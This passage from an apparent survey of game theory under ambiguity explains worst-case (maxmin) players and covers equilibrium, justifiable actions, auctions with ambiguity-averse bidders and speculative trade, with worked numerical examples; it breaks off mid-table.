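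T has become more attractive, yet the player chooses it less often because a smaller share of T now offsets B's weakness in state 1. An expected-utility player with a fixed prior of 0.5 would switch entirely to T, since T is now worth 3 and B only 2. An observer could still describe the worst-case player as an expected-utility player only by claiming that the player's beliefs about the rival's costs had changed, even though the player had learned nothing new about them.

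When players have private information and choose after learning their types, the minimax argument applies to each type separately and gives each type its own least favourable distribution. These distributions may not all be updates of a single prior in the set. In the four-state example from Kajii and Ui, β is best after both signals only under a prior that gives states 2a and 2b a combined probability of at most one third, but that probability is known to be one half.

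One can always build a single prior for a player by giving each signal some positive weight and pairing it with the least favourable distribution for that signal. If the prior set is rectangular, it contains some prior built this way. Otherwise, the prior may contradict something the player knows, in which case expected-utility players could play the same way only by believing things that the evidence rules out.

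### Safe actions that fit no prior

The equivalence can fail completely for action-based equilibria. In the game with α, β and γ, the safe action γ has a payoff of 1, while under any prior, α or β has an expected payoff of at least 5. No expected-utility player with these payoffs would therefore choose γ.

A lemma that David Pearce published in 1984 shows that, in finite problems, an action is a best choice under some prior exactly when no randomised action gives a higher expected payoff in every state. γ fails this test because an even toss between α and β gives a higher expected payoff in every state. Only a worst-case player who does not randomise would choose such an action.

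Greinecker and Kuzmics illustrate the point with a variant of Ellsberg's urns. One urn holds 49 white and 51 black balls, and another holds 100 white and black balls in unknown proportion. A person can bet on black or on white from the unknown urn, or on white from the known urn, for the same prize. The bet on the known urn wins with probability 0.49. Under any prior, at least one of the other two bets wins with probability 0.5 or more. Someone who picks the known urn must therefore be averse to ambiguity and unable or unwilling to hedge with Raiffa's coin, which would raise the chance of winning to 0.5.

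### Does more ambiguity aversion make more actions possible?

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, ask which actions an observer should consider possible if the observer knows a player's attitude to ambiguity but not the player's beliefs. They call an action *justifiable* if it is a best choice under at least one belief. Their players have smooth ambiguity preferences, in which the function φ bends more sharply the more the player dislikes ambiguity.

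| Action | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 |
| m | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| b | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the player considers only two distributions, one that makes state 1 certain and one that makes state 2 certain. A player who is neutral to ambiguity never chooses m, because t or b is always worth at least one half. Let φ(x) = x^(1/θ), where a higher θ means more ambiguity aversion. With equal weights on the two distributions, t and b are each as good as a sure payoff of (½)^θ. This payoff falls to one third when θ reaches log₂ 3, or about 1.58, and m is justifiable for any θ at or above that value.

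The actions t and b remain justifiable however high θ is, since a player who is nearly certain of state 1 will always choose b. But fewer beliefs support them as θ rises. At θ = 2, a player must put a weight of at least 0.58 on state 1 to justify b, up from 0.5 for a neutral player. Battigalli and colleagues prove more generally that when φ becomes more concave, making the player more averse to ambiguity, every justifiable action stays justifiable and others may become so. An observer may therefore be able to rule out fewer actions.

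If the player can commit to a coin toss between t and b, which is worth one half in each state, m never becomes justifiable. In a 2015 working-paper version, Battigalli and colleagues note that ambiguity attitudes do not affect which actions are justifiable when every randomisation is feasible, which agrees with the minimax argument.

Risk aversion has a similar effect. *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* (Weinstein, 2016) shows that a game's set of rationalizable actions grows as players become more risk averse and shrinks as they become more risk loving. An action is rationalizable if it survives when players repeatedly discard every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the actions that remain.

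The working paper gives a small game in which ambiguity aversion enlarges this set for both players. Player 1 again chooses between t, m and b, but the columns are now player 2's two actions, so player 1 is uncertain about what an opponent will do. Player 2 earns 1 for playing column 1 against t or b, or column 2 against m, and nothing otherwise. If m is not justifiable, player 2 has no reason to play column 2, so player 1 chooses b and the only possible outcome is b with column 1. If player 1's θ is log₂ 3 or more, m is justifiable and all six combinations of actions are possible.

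The worst-prior rule is the limit of the smooth model as ambiguity aversion grows without bound, but Battigalli and colleagues find that it can rule out an action that is justifiable at every finite level of aversion. If we add an action h to the table that pays 2/7 in state 1 and 6/7 in state 2, a neutral player who weights the states equally values it at 4/7, more than any other action. It is therefore also justifiable for every more averse player in the smooth model. Under the worst-prior rule, h is never the best choice, because the player's choice depends only on which distributions have positive weight, not on how much weight they have. If only state 1 is possible, the player chooses b; if only state 2 is possible, the player chooses t; and if both are possible, m's worst payoff of 1/3 beats h's 2/7.

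The exception holds only if the player is limited to those two extreme distributions. A worst-case player who may hold any closed set of priors could hold the single prior one half and choose h. Greater ambiguity aversion then corresponds to a wider set, and widening the set can make the player switch from one choice to another. If the probability of state 1 lies within w of one half, h is worth 4(1 − w)/7. A player who does not randomise chooses h until w exceeds 5/12, and m after that.

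### When one player's doubts help another

A wider prior set can also raise an opponent's payoff. For example, suppose a firm must decide whether to enter a market without knowing whether demand is high or low. Entering pays 3 if demand is high and −3 if it is low, and staying out pays 0. At the same time, an incumbent chooses the size of its plant.

| Incumbent's plant | Payoff if the entrant stays out | Payoff if the entrant enters |
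|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 | 1 |
| Small | 4 | 2 |

If the entrant is sure that the probability of high demand is 0.6, entering is worth 0.6, so it enters. The incumbent then builds the small plant and gets 2. If the entrant considers any probability from 0.4 to 0.8 possible, entering is worth −0.6. Entering with probability q is worth −0.6q, so randomising does not help, and the entrant stays out. The incumbent then builds the large plant and gets 6, although its own information and beliefs have not changed.

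Kajii and Ui use this kind of influence to argue that worst-case players matter even to someone who considers their behaviour irrational. A textbook Bayesian who plays against them will choose differently and get a different payoff. But the incumbent doesn't need to know what kind of player it faces, because an expected-utility entrant with a prior of 0.4 would also stay out. Opponents don't always gain from the entrant's doubts. A supplier that earned money from each new firm would lose.

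### Ties under complete ignorance

When players know nothing about the probabilities, the worst-prior rule produces many ties. Suppose action f yields 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while action g yields 0 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. Then g *weakly dominates* f, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. If the prior set contains every distribution, the worst prior makes state 1 certain, so f, g and every mixture of them are worth 0, and the player may choose f.

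An expected-utility player who was certain of state 1 would also be indifferent, so the equivalence still holds. The tie disappears if every prior in the closed set gives each state a positive probability. The worst prior for g then gives g a strictly higher expected payoff than f, and f's worst-case value can't exceed its expected payoff under that prior, so f is worth less than g.

*Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2016) shows how badly these ties can weaken predictions. Two people want to meet on a street with four possible meeting places, in order, LL, L, R and RR. Each person starts at one of the four and prefers to meet near it, but cares most about meeting at all. Neither has any idea where the other starts.

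Suppose some types of player 1 go to LL and the others to RR. Wherever player 2 goes, the worst result is that they miss each other, so Wald's rule makes player 2 indifferent among all four places. A player 2 who starts at LL might go to L, where a meeting is impossible, or walk to RR at the far end of the street. By Nehama's formula, at least 96% of the pure strategy profiles in this game are equilibria. Much of this depends on players not hedging, since a coin toss between LL and RR would give player 2 an even chance of a meeting whatever player 1's type.

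Nehama's remedy is the *MINthenMAX* rule, under which a player compares the worst outcomes and breaks ties by the best. Player 2 now rejects L and R, where no meeting can happen, and picks whichever of LL and RR is closer. It is an equilibrium for every type of both players to do this, and also for everyone to go to the same place.

Breaking ties by the second-worst outcome would make the choice depend on how finely one describes the states. Suppose one action yields 0 in state 1 and 3 in state 2, while another yields 2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Both have a worst outcome of 0, and the first has the better second-worst outcome, 3 against 2. Now split state 1 into two states that differ only in an irrelevant detail. The outcomes become 0, 0, 3 and 2, 2, 0, and the second action has the better second-worst outcome. MINthenMAX prefers the first action under both descriptions because it breaks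 the tie by the best outcome, which is still 3 against 2.

Nehama proves that MINthenMAX breaks as many of Wald's ties as any other rule that meets three conditions. The rule must never rank an action below one that is no better in any state, and it must ignore both the names of the states and irrelevant splits like the one above. MINthenMAX still allows some weakly dominated choices. For example, it ranks an action that pays 0, 1 and 5 in three states equal to one that pays 0, 2 and 5.

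Nehama also gives a simple two-player game that has no equilibrium under the MINthenMAX refinement, whereas an equilibrium in randomised strategies always exists under Wald's rule. The usual existence proof does not apply to MINthenMAX because the rule is discontinuous. The slightest difference between the worst outcomes overrides any difference between the best ones.

### What would tell the two kinds of player apart?

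If a player can randomise and commit to a plan, an observer who sees only one plan in one game can't tell whether the player is a worst-case player or an expected-utility player with an unknown prior. To tell them apart, the observer needs to vary the game or restrict the player's options.

Suppose choosing T earns an extra 0.01 in both states. An expected-utility player with a prior of 0.5 now always chooses T. The worst-case player still chooses T with probability one third, because a bonus that is the same in both states doesn't change which mixture makes the expected payoffs equal in the two states. The same is true of any bonus below 1.2. A player who keeps to this mixture as the bonus varies therefore does not have a fixed prior.

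Another test is to charge players for randomising. The worst-case player values the one-third mixture at 2 and the better pure option, B, at 1.6, so would give up as much as 0.4 to randomise. An expected-utility player would give up nothing. This difference holds for a choice against nature, but in a game against people who can see the randomising device, either kind of player might pay for it because of its effect on the opponents.

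Several choices by the same person, made with the same information, can also show that no single prior explains them all, as with Ellsberg's three-colour urn, provided the person does not combine the bets into a hedge.

When a player cannot randomise, a single choice of a safe action such as γ or the bet on the known urn is enough, provided the observer is sure of the player's utilities. If the payoffs in the table with t, m and b are sums of money, an expected-utility player with utility function c^(1/θ) also starts to find m justifiable at θ = log₂ 3, so either risk aversion or ambiguity aversion could explain the choice of m. Battigalli and colleagues point out in the working paper that experimenters can avoid this problem by using only two prizes and varying the chance of winning the better one, because risk aversion then cannot affect the choice. The bet on the known urn already has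 this form.

The available options can also keep an observer who knows the player's exact attitude to risk from detecting ambiguity aversion. Greinecker and Kuzmics study traders who place *limit orders*, which fix in advance how much to buy or sell at each possible price. An order can buy at some prices and sell at others very close to them, so small differences in the price can randomise the trade as a coin flip would. Suppose that no single price has a positive probability, or that the trader is not risk loving. Then, whenever a randomised order would beat a given order under every model the trader considers possible, some ordinary order would too. An expected-utility trader with the same attitude to risk could therefore have placed any order that an ambiguity-averse trader places, even if neither randomises.

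## How do worst-case bidders behave in auctions?

In a sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins. The winner pays their own bid in a *first-price auction* and the second-highest bid in a *second-price auction*. The textbook theory assumes *private values*, meaning that each bidder knows what the item is worth to them. It also assumes that bidders treat their rivals' values as independent draws from one known distribution. *Sealed bid auctions with uncertainty averse bidders* (Lo, 1998) keeps private values but gives each bidder a set of distributions for the rivals' values.

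### The first-price equilibrium

Suppose there are two bidders, with values between 0 and 1. Let F(x) be the probability, under one distribution in the set, that the rival's value is at most x, and suppose that the rival's bid β(x) rises with x. A bidder with value v who bids b beats every rival whose value is below β⁻¹(b), so the bid is worth

$$(v-b)\,\min_{F}F\big(\beta^{-1}(b)\big).$$

A bidder with value v who wins with a bid of b earns v − b under every prior, so the priors differ only in the chance of winning. The worst prior makes the rival's value as high as the set allows. Let L(x), the *lower envelope*, be the lowest value of F(x) among the distribution functions F in the set. On a bounded range of values, L is also a distribution function, although it may not belong to the set. The bidder therefore acts like an expected-utility bidder with the prior L.

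If L has a density ℓ, the best bid balances the cost of paying more against the gain from winning more often, which gives L(v)β′(v) = (v − β(v))ℓ(v). This says that the derivative of β(v)L(v) is vℓ(v), so

$$\beta(v)=\frac{1}{L(v)}\int_0^v x\,\ell(x)\,dx.$$

A bidder bids the rival's average value under L, given that it is below v.

Now let the prior set contain the distributions F(x) = xᵏ for k between 1 and 2. The case k = 1 is the uniform distribution, and a higher k makes high values more likely. The function x² is the lowest of these at every x, so worst-case bidders bid 2v/3. Expected-utility bidders with the uniform prior bid v/2.

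The table compares two bids by a bidder with a value of 0.6, against a rival who bids two thirds of their value.

| Bid | Profit from winning | Chance of winning, k = 1 | Expected profit, k = 1 | Chance of winning, k = 2 | Expected profit, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.135 | 0.20 | 0.061 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.36 | 0.072 |

Raising the bid from 0.3 to 0.4 reduces the profit from winning by a third under either prior. It raises the chance of winning by a third under the uniform prior, which is not enough to make up for the smaller profit, and by more than three quarters under the worst prior, which is enough.

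Because k = 2 is the worst prior for every bid, a bidder cannot hedge by randomising between bids, and this equilibrium is both action-based and distribution-based. If the distribution functions cross, different bids can have different worst priors, and a bidder may gain by randomising.

### Why the two auctions raise different amounts

In a second-price auction, worst-case bidders bid their true values, as expected-utility bidders do. The winner pays the rival's bid, so a bidder who values the item at v profits from winning only when the rival bids below v. Bidding v wins in exactly those cases. A higher bid can only add wins at a loss, and a lower bid can only give up profitable wins. Bidding v is therefore at least as good as any other bid whatever the rival does. Its expected profit is at least as high under every prior, so its minimum expected profit across priors is at least as high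 too.

If both values really are uniform, the higher one averages 2/3 and the lower one 1/3, so the second-price auction raises 1/3 on average. The first-price auction would also raise 1/3 if the bidders knew the distribution and bid v/2, an instance of the *revenue equivalence theorem*. With worst-case bidders, the winner pays two thirds of the higher value, so the first-price auction raises 4/9. The two auctions raise the same amount, 8/15, only if k really is 2, as the bidders fear.

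The seller gains from the first-price auction, but it looks no worse to the bidders, because at the worst prior a bidder with value v expects v³/3 from either auction. Lo proved that for one family of prior sets, the first-price auction *Pareto dominates* the second-price auction, meaning that some participants prefer the first-price auction and nobody prefers the second-price auction.

Other prior sets give different rankings. Bidders in a first-price auction bid more when a slightly higher bid would raise their chance of winning by a larger proportion. This proportional gain depends on the *reversed hazard rate*, f/F, which is the ratio of the density to the distribution function. Suppose bidders put probability 1 − ε on a known distribution and allow any distribution for the remaining ε. In the worst case, the rival has the highest possible value with probability ε. This multiplies the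 chance of winning by 1 − ε for every bid that a bidder with a lower value might make. The chance of winning is lower, but the proportional gain from bidding more is unchanged, so those bidders bid exactly as they would if they trusted the known distribution.

Pessimism can even lower bids. Suppose bidders consider two distributions of rivals' values: the uniform one, and one that spreads 50% of rivals evenly between 0 and 0.5 and puts 5% between 0.5 and 0.75 and 45% above 0.75. The second is worse for bidders whatever they bid. A bidder with a value of 0.75 bids 0.28, compared with 0.375 under the uniform prior, because few rivals have values just below theirs to outbid. If values really are uniform, the first-price auction raises about 0.316, less than the second-price auction's 0.333.

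*Revenue effects of ambiguity in multi-unit auctions*, by Bougt, Ghosh and Liu, ranks four auction formats by revenue when several identical items are for sale, each bidder wants one, and the prior set is rich enough. The auction in which winners pay their own bids raises the most, followed by a series of first-price auctions, then a series of second-price auctions. A single auction in which every winner pays the highest losing bid raises the least.

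### Not knowing how many rivals there are

The xᵏ example also describes a bidder who knows that values are uniform but not whether there are one or two rivals. With k rivals, the chance that all have values below x is xᵏ. A worst-case bidder who thinks there may well be two rivals therefore bids 2v/3 even when there is only one.

If the seller announces that there is only one rival, bids fall to v/2 and revenue falls from 4/9 to 1/3. Announcing that there are two rivals changes nothing. So bidders want the number revealed, and the seller prefers to hide it. In a second-price auction, the number does not affect anyone's bid. Levin and Ozdenoren (2004), in *Auctions with uncertain numbers of bidders*, found more generally that worst-case bidders want the number revealed in a first-price auction, do not care in a second-price auction, and prefer the second-price auction to the first-price one.

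Kong (2020), in *Not knowing the competition*, documents that bidders in a government programme's auctions were unsure how many others would enter. First-price auctions in the programme raised significantly more than *English auctions*, where the price rises until one bidder is left. However, Kong explains this gap by risk aversion among bidders who know the odds of entry, so the data do not show that bidders guard against the worst prior.

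### Selling insurance to the bidders

A seller who knows that values are uniform can profit from the bidders' fear that k is 2. In the first-price auction, a bidder with a value of 0.6 earns 0.2 by winning and nothing by losing, so the bidder's expected payoff at the worst prior is 0.072. The seller could instead charge 0.528 after a win and pay the bidder 0.072 after a loss, which would leave the bidder just as satisfied, with a guaranteed 0.072. Since the seller believes this bidder wins 60% of the time, the seller expects to give up 0.12 in the first-price auction but only 0.072 under the new terms.

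If the seller does this for every value, average revenue rises to 1/2.

| Auction, with k between 1 and 2 and values really uniform | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| Second-price | 0.333 |
| First-price | 0.444 |
| First-price with insurance | 0.500 |

*Optimal auctions with ambiguity* (Bose, Ozdenoren and Pape, 2006) proves that a seller can replace any auction with a *full insurance auction*, in which a bidder's profit does not depend on the rival's value, without losing revenue, if the bidders' prior set contains all of the seller's priors. The main difficulty is to stop bidders from pretending to have a different value. The change in payments averages zero under the worst prior of the bidder it was designed for, and it averages zero or favours the seller under every other prior in the bidders' set. Imitating a bidder with a different value is therefore never more attractive than before.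 Full insurance is the only optimal auction if the seller has one prior and the bidders consider every distribution close enough to it.

Bose and colleagues work out the best auction for bidders who put probability 1 − ε on the seller's distribution and allow any distribution for the remaining ε. If the seller's distribution is uniform, the seller should refuse to sell to anyone with a value below (1 − ε)/(2 − ε).

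| ε | Lowest value that can win | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.417 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.519 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 |

As ambiguity grows, the seller earns more and leaves the item unsold less often. At ε = 1, the seller takes the winner's full value. The seller can run this auction by charging the winner their own bid and giving everyone who bids above the minimum a gift that grows with their bid. Bidding one's true value is then an equilibrium.

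Risk aversion does not have the same effect. Bose and colleagues cite a 1984 result by Maskin and Riley that when bidders dislike variation in their net gains, full insurance raises only as much revenue as a second-price auction and strictly less than a first-price auction.

Few real auctions pay losing bidders, though Amsterdam auctions can pay one a premium. *Auction design with ambiguity* (Baik and Hwang, 2021) offers one explanation for why such payments are rare. It assumes the bidders consider all distributions within some distance of the seller's. If the seller cannot pay losers, no auction that always gives the item to the bidder with the highest value raises more than the first-price auction. In a second-price auction, the winner's profit depends on the rival's value, and this extra ambiguity can make bidders willing to pay less. A first-price auction is also easier to run, because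 the seller does not need to know the bidders' prior sets. Baik and Hwang add that the ranking of first-price and second-price auctions depends on those sets, as Bodoh-Creed (2012) had shown.

### Watching the price fall

In a *descending* or *Dutch auction*, the price starts high and falls until someone stops it and buys. Expected-utility bidders treat this as a first-price auction, since they only choose the price at which to stop. Worst-case bidders may not, because as they wait they learn that their rival's value cannot be very high, or the rival would have stopped the auction already.

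In *Robust Bidding and Revenue in Descending Price Auctions*, Auster and Kellner (2019) assume full Bayesian updating, meaning that bidders update every prior in their set by Bayes' rule. Once the price has fallen far enough to show that the rival's value is below x, a prior with distribution function F puts the chance that it is also below some lower value y at F(y)/F(x). A bidder considering whether to wait evaluates waiting under the prior that makes this ratio smallest. For a short wait, that is the prior with the highest reversed hazard rate at x. In equilibrium, bidders bid like expected-utility bidders whose prior has the highest reversed hazard rate in the set at each value.

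In the xᵏ example, k = 2 has the highest rate everywhere, so the descending auction also leads to bids of 2v/3. The results differ for the bidders who consider the uniform distribution and the one with few values between 0.5 and 0.75. Before the auction, a bidder with a value of 0.75 mostly fears a rival above 0.75, whom it would be expensive to beat. As the price falls, that fear disappears. The bidder now worries that the rival is just below 0.75 and about to stop the auction, which is more likely under the uniform distribution. The bidder stops at 0.375 instead of 0.28. If values really are uniform, the descending auction raises about 0.361, more than either sealed-bid auction. (Auster and Kellner assume smooth densities, but smoothing the jumps in this example would barely change the numbers.)

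Bidders in the descending auction are dynamically inconsistent, since they stop at a higher price than they would have chosen in advance. Auster and Kellner assume that bidders foresee this and rule out any plan they would later abandon. Under this assumption, Auster and Kellner prove that the descending auction never raises less revenue than the first-price auction, and raises strictly more unless one prior has the highest reversed hazard rate at every value.

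This result depends on the updating rule. Under Hanany and colleagues' rule, which protects the original plan, the two auctions remain equivalent. Pahlke's method can reproduce the higher bids without inconsistency, but only by giving bidders a larger set of priors in the descending auction than in the first-price one.

Auster and Kellner cite a field experiment, published in 1999, in which David Lucking-Reiley sold pairs of identical trading cards over the internet. The descending auctions raised 30% more than the first-price auctions. Differences in participation account for part of the gap, but individual bidders also bid more in the descending format.

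### When the item's worth is ambiguous too

A company bidding for drilling rights does not know how much oil it would get. Yang therefore lets a state include each bidder's private signal and the item's true value to each bidder. The prior set covers the rivals' signals and all the bidders' values. The auction breaks ties at random with known odds.

Doubt about the field's worth pushes bids down. Suppose a company knows only that the field's expected worth is between 4 and 8 million dollars, and that its rivals' bids reveal nothing more about it. The worst prior for any bid sets the expected worth at 4 million, so the company bids 4 million in a second-price auction. An expected-utility company with a best guess of 6 million would bid 6 million. In a first-price auction, doubt about the rivals may also push bids up, so the theory does not predict in general whether bids will be higher or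 lower.

Yang's existence theorem does not cover this auction, although he states that it guarantees equilibria of both kinds in such auctions if the bidders are worst-case players. The theorem requires continuous payoffs, but Yang lets bids take any value in an interval, so payoffs jump at ties.

A bidder may have no best bid. Suppose the item is worth 1 to the bidder and the rival bids 0. A bid of 0 wins half the time and earns 0.5 on average, while any small positive bid ε always wins and earns 1 − ε. Halving a positive bid always earns more, because the smaller bid still wins.

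If bids must be whole cents, the best bid is one cent. Any payoff function on a finite set of bids is continuous, so Yang's theorem applies to auctions with a finite grid of bids, however fine. Gretschko and Mass (2024), in *Worst-case equilibria in first-price auctions*, also use a grid of bids in a related model because, they say, random tie-breaking requires one to ensure that an equilibrium exists.

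An equilibrium may still exist with a continuum of bids, but proving it requires another argument, such as one based on the conditions developed for discontinuous games with expected-utility players. Lo's equilibrium avoids the difficulty because values are continuous and bids rise with them, so ties have probability zero. Yang's theorem does not cover Lo's equilibrium, because it allows only finitely many types. Yang leaves open whether his auction has an action-based equilibrium in which no bidder randomises.

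### Not knowing how rivals will bid

In the models so far, bidders know how each rival's bid depends on that rival's value. Mass drops this assumption in *Strategies under Strategic Uncertainty*. Each bidder knows the distribution of values but expects rivals to make whichever rationalizable bids are worst for that bidder.

Suppose that each of two bidders has a value of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and that ties go to the bidder with the higher value. A bidder with value 1 can earn 0.5 on average by bidding 0, since that beats a rival with value 0, so the bidder should never bid above 0.5. In the worst case, a rival with value 1 bids 0.5. Beating that rival would earn the bidder at most 0.5, which is no better than bidding 0, so the bidder bids 0. If both bidders reason this way, the seller earns nothing, whereas the ordinary equilibrium would earn the seller 0.25 on average. Bidders who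 are unsure of their rivals' strategies can therefore bid less, even where uncertainty about values would lead them to bid more.

Gretschko and Mass combine the two doubts differently. Their bidders know only the average of their rivals' values. Each bidder considers possible distributions and the equilibria that fit them, assumes the combination that would leave them worst off, and maximises expected utility under that assumption. A bidder whose value is below the average can imagine that no rival has a lower value, so they expect to earn nothing and bid their full value. Bidders with higher values bid less than their value but more than anyone with a lower value. The auction then raises more revenue than a second-price auction, whatever the true distribution is.

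If a bidder with value v cannot rule out any rival bids, the worst-prior rule gives no guidance, because any bid below v could lose. Kasberger and Schlag (2022), in *Robust Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, instead minimise the largest possible *loss*, which is the gap between what a bid earns and what the best bid would have earned. A bid of b loses b if the rival bids nothing, and almost v − b if the rival bids slightly more than b. A bidder who does not randomise therefore minimises the largest possible loss by bidding v/2. Kasberger and Schlag also derive bids for bidders who can rule out some environments, and report that these bids outperformed those of real bidders in laboratory and field data.

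Work on this problem continues because of online advertising, where software bids in huge numbers of first-price auctions. *Prior-Independent Bidding Strategies for First-Price Auctions* (2025) studies a buyer with no prior on the highest competing bid and assumes that this bid is independent of the buyer's value. It justifies the assumption by noting that advertisers learn about the user before they bid and can bid separately for each group of users.

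### Laboratory auctions

People in first-price auction experiments usually bid more than risk-neutral theory predicts. The standard explanation is risk aversion, but Salo and Weber (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, showed that ambiguity aversion could also explain the high bids, by making bidders underestimate their chances of winning. Bids alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a bidder who knows that values are uniform and whose utility is the square root of profit bids 2v/3, the same as the worst-case bidder in the xᵏ example.

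Chen, Katuščák and Ozdenoren (2007), in *Sealed bid auctions with ambiguity*, separated the two explanations by varying what bidders knew. They ran 20 sessions at the University of Michigan with eight subjects each, 160 in total. Subjects bid against each other in pairs for 30 rounds, in either first-price or second-price auctions. Each bidder's value was a whole number from 1 to 100, drawn from a low or a high distribution. The low one gave values up to 50 with probability 3/4, and the high one with probability 1/4. Within each half, all values were equally likely. The chance that a value came from the low distribution was always 70%, but bidders were told this in only half of the sessions.

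In the first-price auction, ambiguity should not affect bidders with values up to 50, because both distributions have the same reversed hazard rate in that range. Worst-case bidders with values above 50 should fear the high distribution and bid more. For example, a risk-neutral bidder with a value of 100 should bid about 45 if told the odds, and up to 62.5 if not told.

In the first five rounds, subjects who had not been told the odds instead bid less than those who had (p = 0.012), and revenue was lower too. The difference faded over time and was not significant over all 30 rounds.

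| Average revenue, in points | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 1–30 |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, odds known | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| First-price, odds unknown | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Second-price, odds known | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| Second-price, odds unknown | 36.2 | 33.9 |

In the second-price auction, ambiguity had no significant effect on bids, as the theory predicts. But subjects bid more than their values, and the error grew with experience, reaching 7% to 9% in the last 20 rounds.

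Chen and colleagues interpret the first-price result as evidence that bidders like ambiguity. They fitted a model that mixes the worst and best priors, using the sessions with known odds to estimate risk aversion, and rejected ambiguity aversion. Their evidence against worst-case bidding is stronger than their evidence for ambiguity seeking. Their model predicts a gap only at values above 50. The gap appeared there in the first round (p = 0.022), but over the first five rounds it was significant at values up to 50 (p = 0.038) and not above 50 (p = 0.31).

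Ordinary beliefs could also produce lower bids. When Chen and colleagues fitted an expected-utility model with learning, the subjects' average initial estimate of the probability of the low distribution was 84%, above the true 70%. A referee suggested that pessimism itself might lead to such a belief, because a bidder who expects to draw low values may assume that the rival, who is in the same position, will draw low values too.

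## Do worst-case players trade more or less than expected-utility players?

Worst-case players are less willing to bet against each other than expected-utility players who disagree about the odds. But they have an extra reason to trade when a deal would remove ambiguity from what they already own. They can also sometimes complete useful trades that expected-utility players would prevent by lying about how much the trade is worth to them.

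### Bets before any information arrives

In a pure bet, player 1 receives an amount f that depends on the state, and player 2 pays it. Suppose that utility is money and that some prior P belongs to both players' sets. Then

$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal P_1}E_Q[f]\le E_P[f]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{Q\in\mathcal P_2}E_Q[-f]\le -E_P[f].$$

The two right-hand sides add up to zero, so the two worst-case values cannot both be positive.

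Two expected-utility players who put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.6 and 0.4 would both accept an even-money bet of 1 on it, each expecting to gain 0.2. Suppose instead that they are worst-case players, and that the first's probability ranges from 0.45 to 0.75 and the second's from 0.25 to 0.55. The midpoints are still 0.6 and 0.4, but each player now values the bet at −0.1 and refuses. No other odds would get both to accept, because the ranges overlap. With ranges of 0.55 to 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.45, they would bet, since each would expect to gain at least 0.1.

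Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Multiple Priors*, show that players with nothing at stake beforehand can agree on some bet if and only if the convex hulls of their prior sets have no member in common. The convex hull of a set consists of all weighted averages of its members. So players may refuse every bet even if they have no prior in common. For example, suppose one player's priors over three states are (1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, ½), and the other's are (0, 1, 0) and (½, 0, ½). Equal thirds is a weighted average of each player's priors, so no bet appeals to both.

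Whether worst-case players trade also depends on the kinds of deal available. A bet on an event has only two possible payoffs, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. In *Agreeable bets with multiple priors* (2006), Kajii and Ui show that worst-case players may agree on some trade even when no bet on a single event would suit them both. This can't happen with expected-utility players.

Suppose that player 1 gives each of three states probability ⅓, while player 2 considers two priors, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0, 0.6, 0.4). For every event, player 1's probability lies between the two that player 2 considers, so player 2 refuses any bet on an event that player 1 likes. But both will accept a contract that gives player 1 payoffs of 0, −3 and 4 in the three states. The contract is worth ⅓ to player 1, and the other side of it is worth at least 0.2 to player 2 under either prior.

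### Can players agree to disagree?

Robert Aumann's *agreement theorem* of 1976 limits the reasons to bet that private information can give expected-utility players. Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann proved that if players start from the same prior, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

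Kajii and Ui extend the theorem to worst-case players. They assume that the players share one set of priors and use full Bayesian updating, which keeps every prior. Each player then has a range of updated probabilities for the event E. If every range is a closed interval and the ranges are common knowledge, at least one probability must lie in all of them.

The proof relies on averaging. Common knowledge means that there is an event F, which everyone knows has occurred, within which a player's range is the same whatever signal t the player receives. Take any prior P from the shared set. For each player,

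$$P(E\mid F)=\sum_{t}P(t\mid F)\,P(E\mid t).$$

Every P(E | t) on the right lies in that player's range. The range is an interval, so it also contains the average of these values. The left side is the same whichever player's signals appear on the right, so it lies in every player's range.

The players can still partly disagree. In Kajii and Ui's game with a small danger, it is common knowledge that player 1 puts the probability of a bad state at 0.1, while player 2 considers probabilities from about 0.05 to 1.

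Maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the priors that made the signal most likely, breaks the theorem. Kajii and Ui's counterexample has four states with probabilities

$$\left(\tfrac{1+t}{5},\ \tfrac{2t}{5},\ \tfrac{2-2t}{5},\ \tfrac{2-t}{5}\right),$$

where t could be anything from 0 to 1. Player 1 learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and player 2 learns whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. After either signal, player 1 keeps a single prior and gives the event {1, 4} probability ½. Player 2 also keeps a single prior, but gives the event probability ⅓. Both would gladly trade a ticket that pays 1 in states 1 and 4 for a price of 0.4, although they started from the same set. Under full Bayesian updating, the ranges are ½ to 1 and ⅓ to 1. Player 1 would pay less than ½ for the ticket, player 2 would want more than 1, and no sale takes place.

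The general condition for ruling out speculation depends only on the players' updated beliefs. A distribution over the states is compatible with a player's beliefs if updating it on any signal to which it gives positive probability yields a belief the player holds after that signal. Kajii and Ui prove that the players have no trade from which everyone expects to gain after every signal if and only if the convex hulls of the players' sets of compatible distributions have a distribution in common. A shared prior set with full Bayesian updating is enough, because every original prior is then compatible with every player's beliefs. It isn't necessary, since the common distribution may be one that nobody held as a prior.

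### Trades that remove ambiguity

All of these results assume that players start with nothing at stake, or with a fixed sum. Worst-case players who already hold bets might gain from rearranging them, but expected-utility players with a common prior still would not, because whatever one expects to gain, the other expects to lose.

In another of Kajii and Ui's examples, both players start from the same prior set. After any signal, player 1 puts the probability of an event at 0.4, and player 2 thinks it could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. Player 1 already holds a contract with player 2 that pays player 1 if the event happens and costs player 1 the same amount, 1, if it doesn't.

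| | Worth to player 1 | Worth to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
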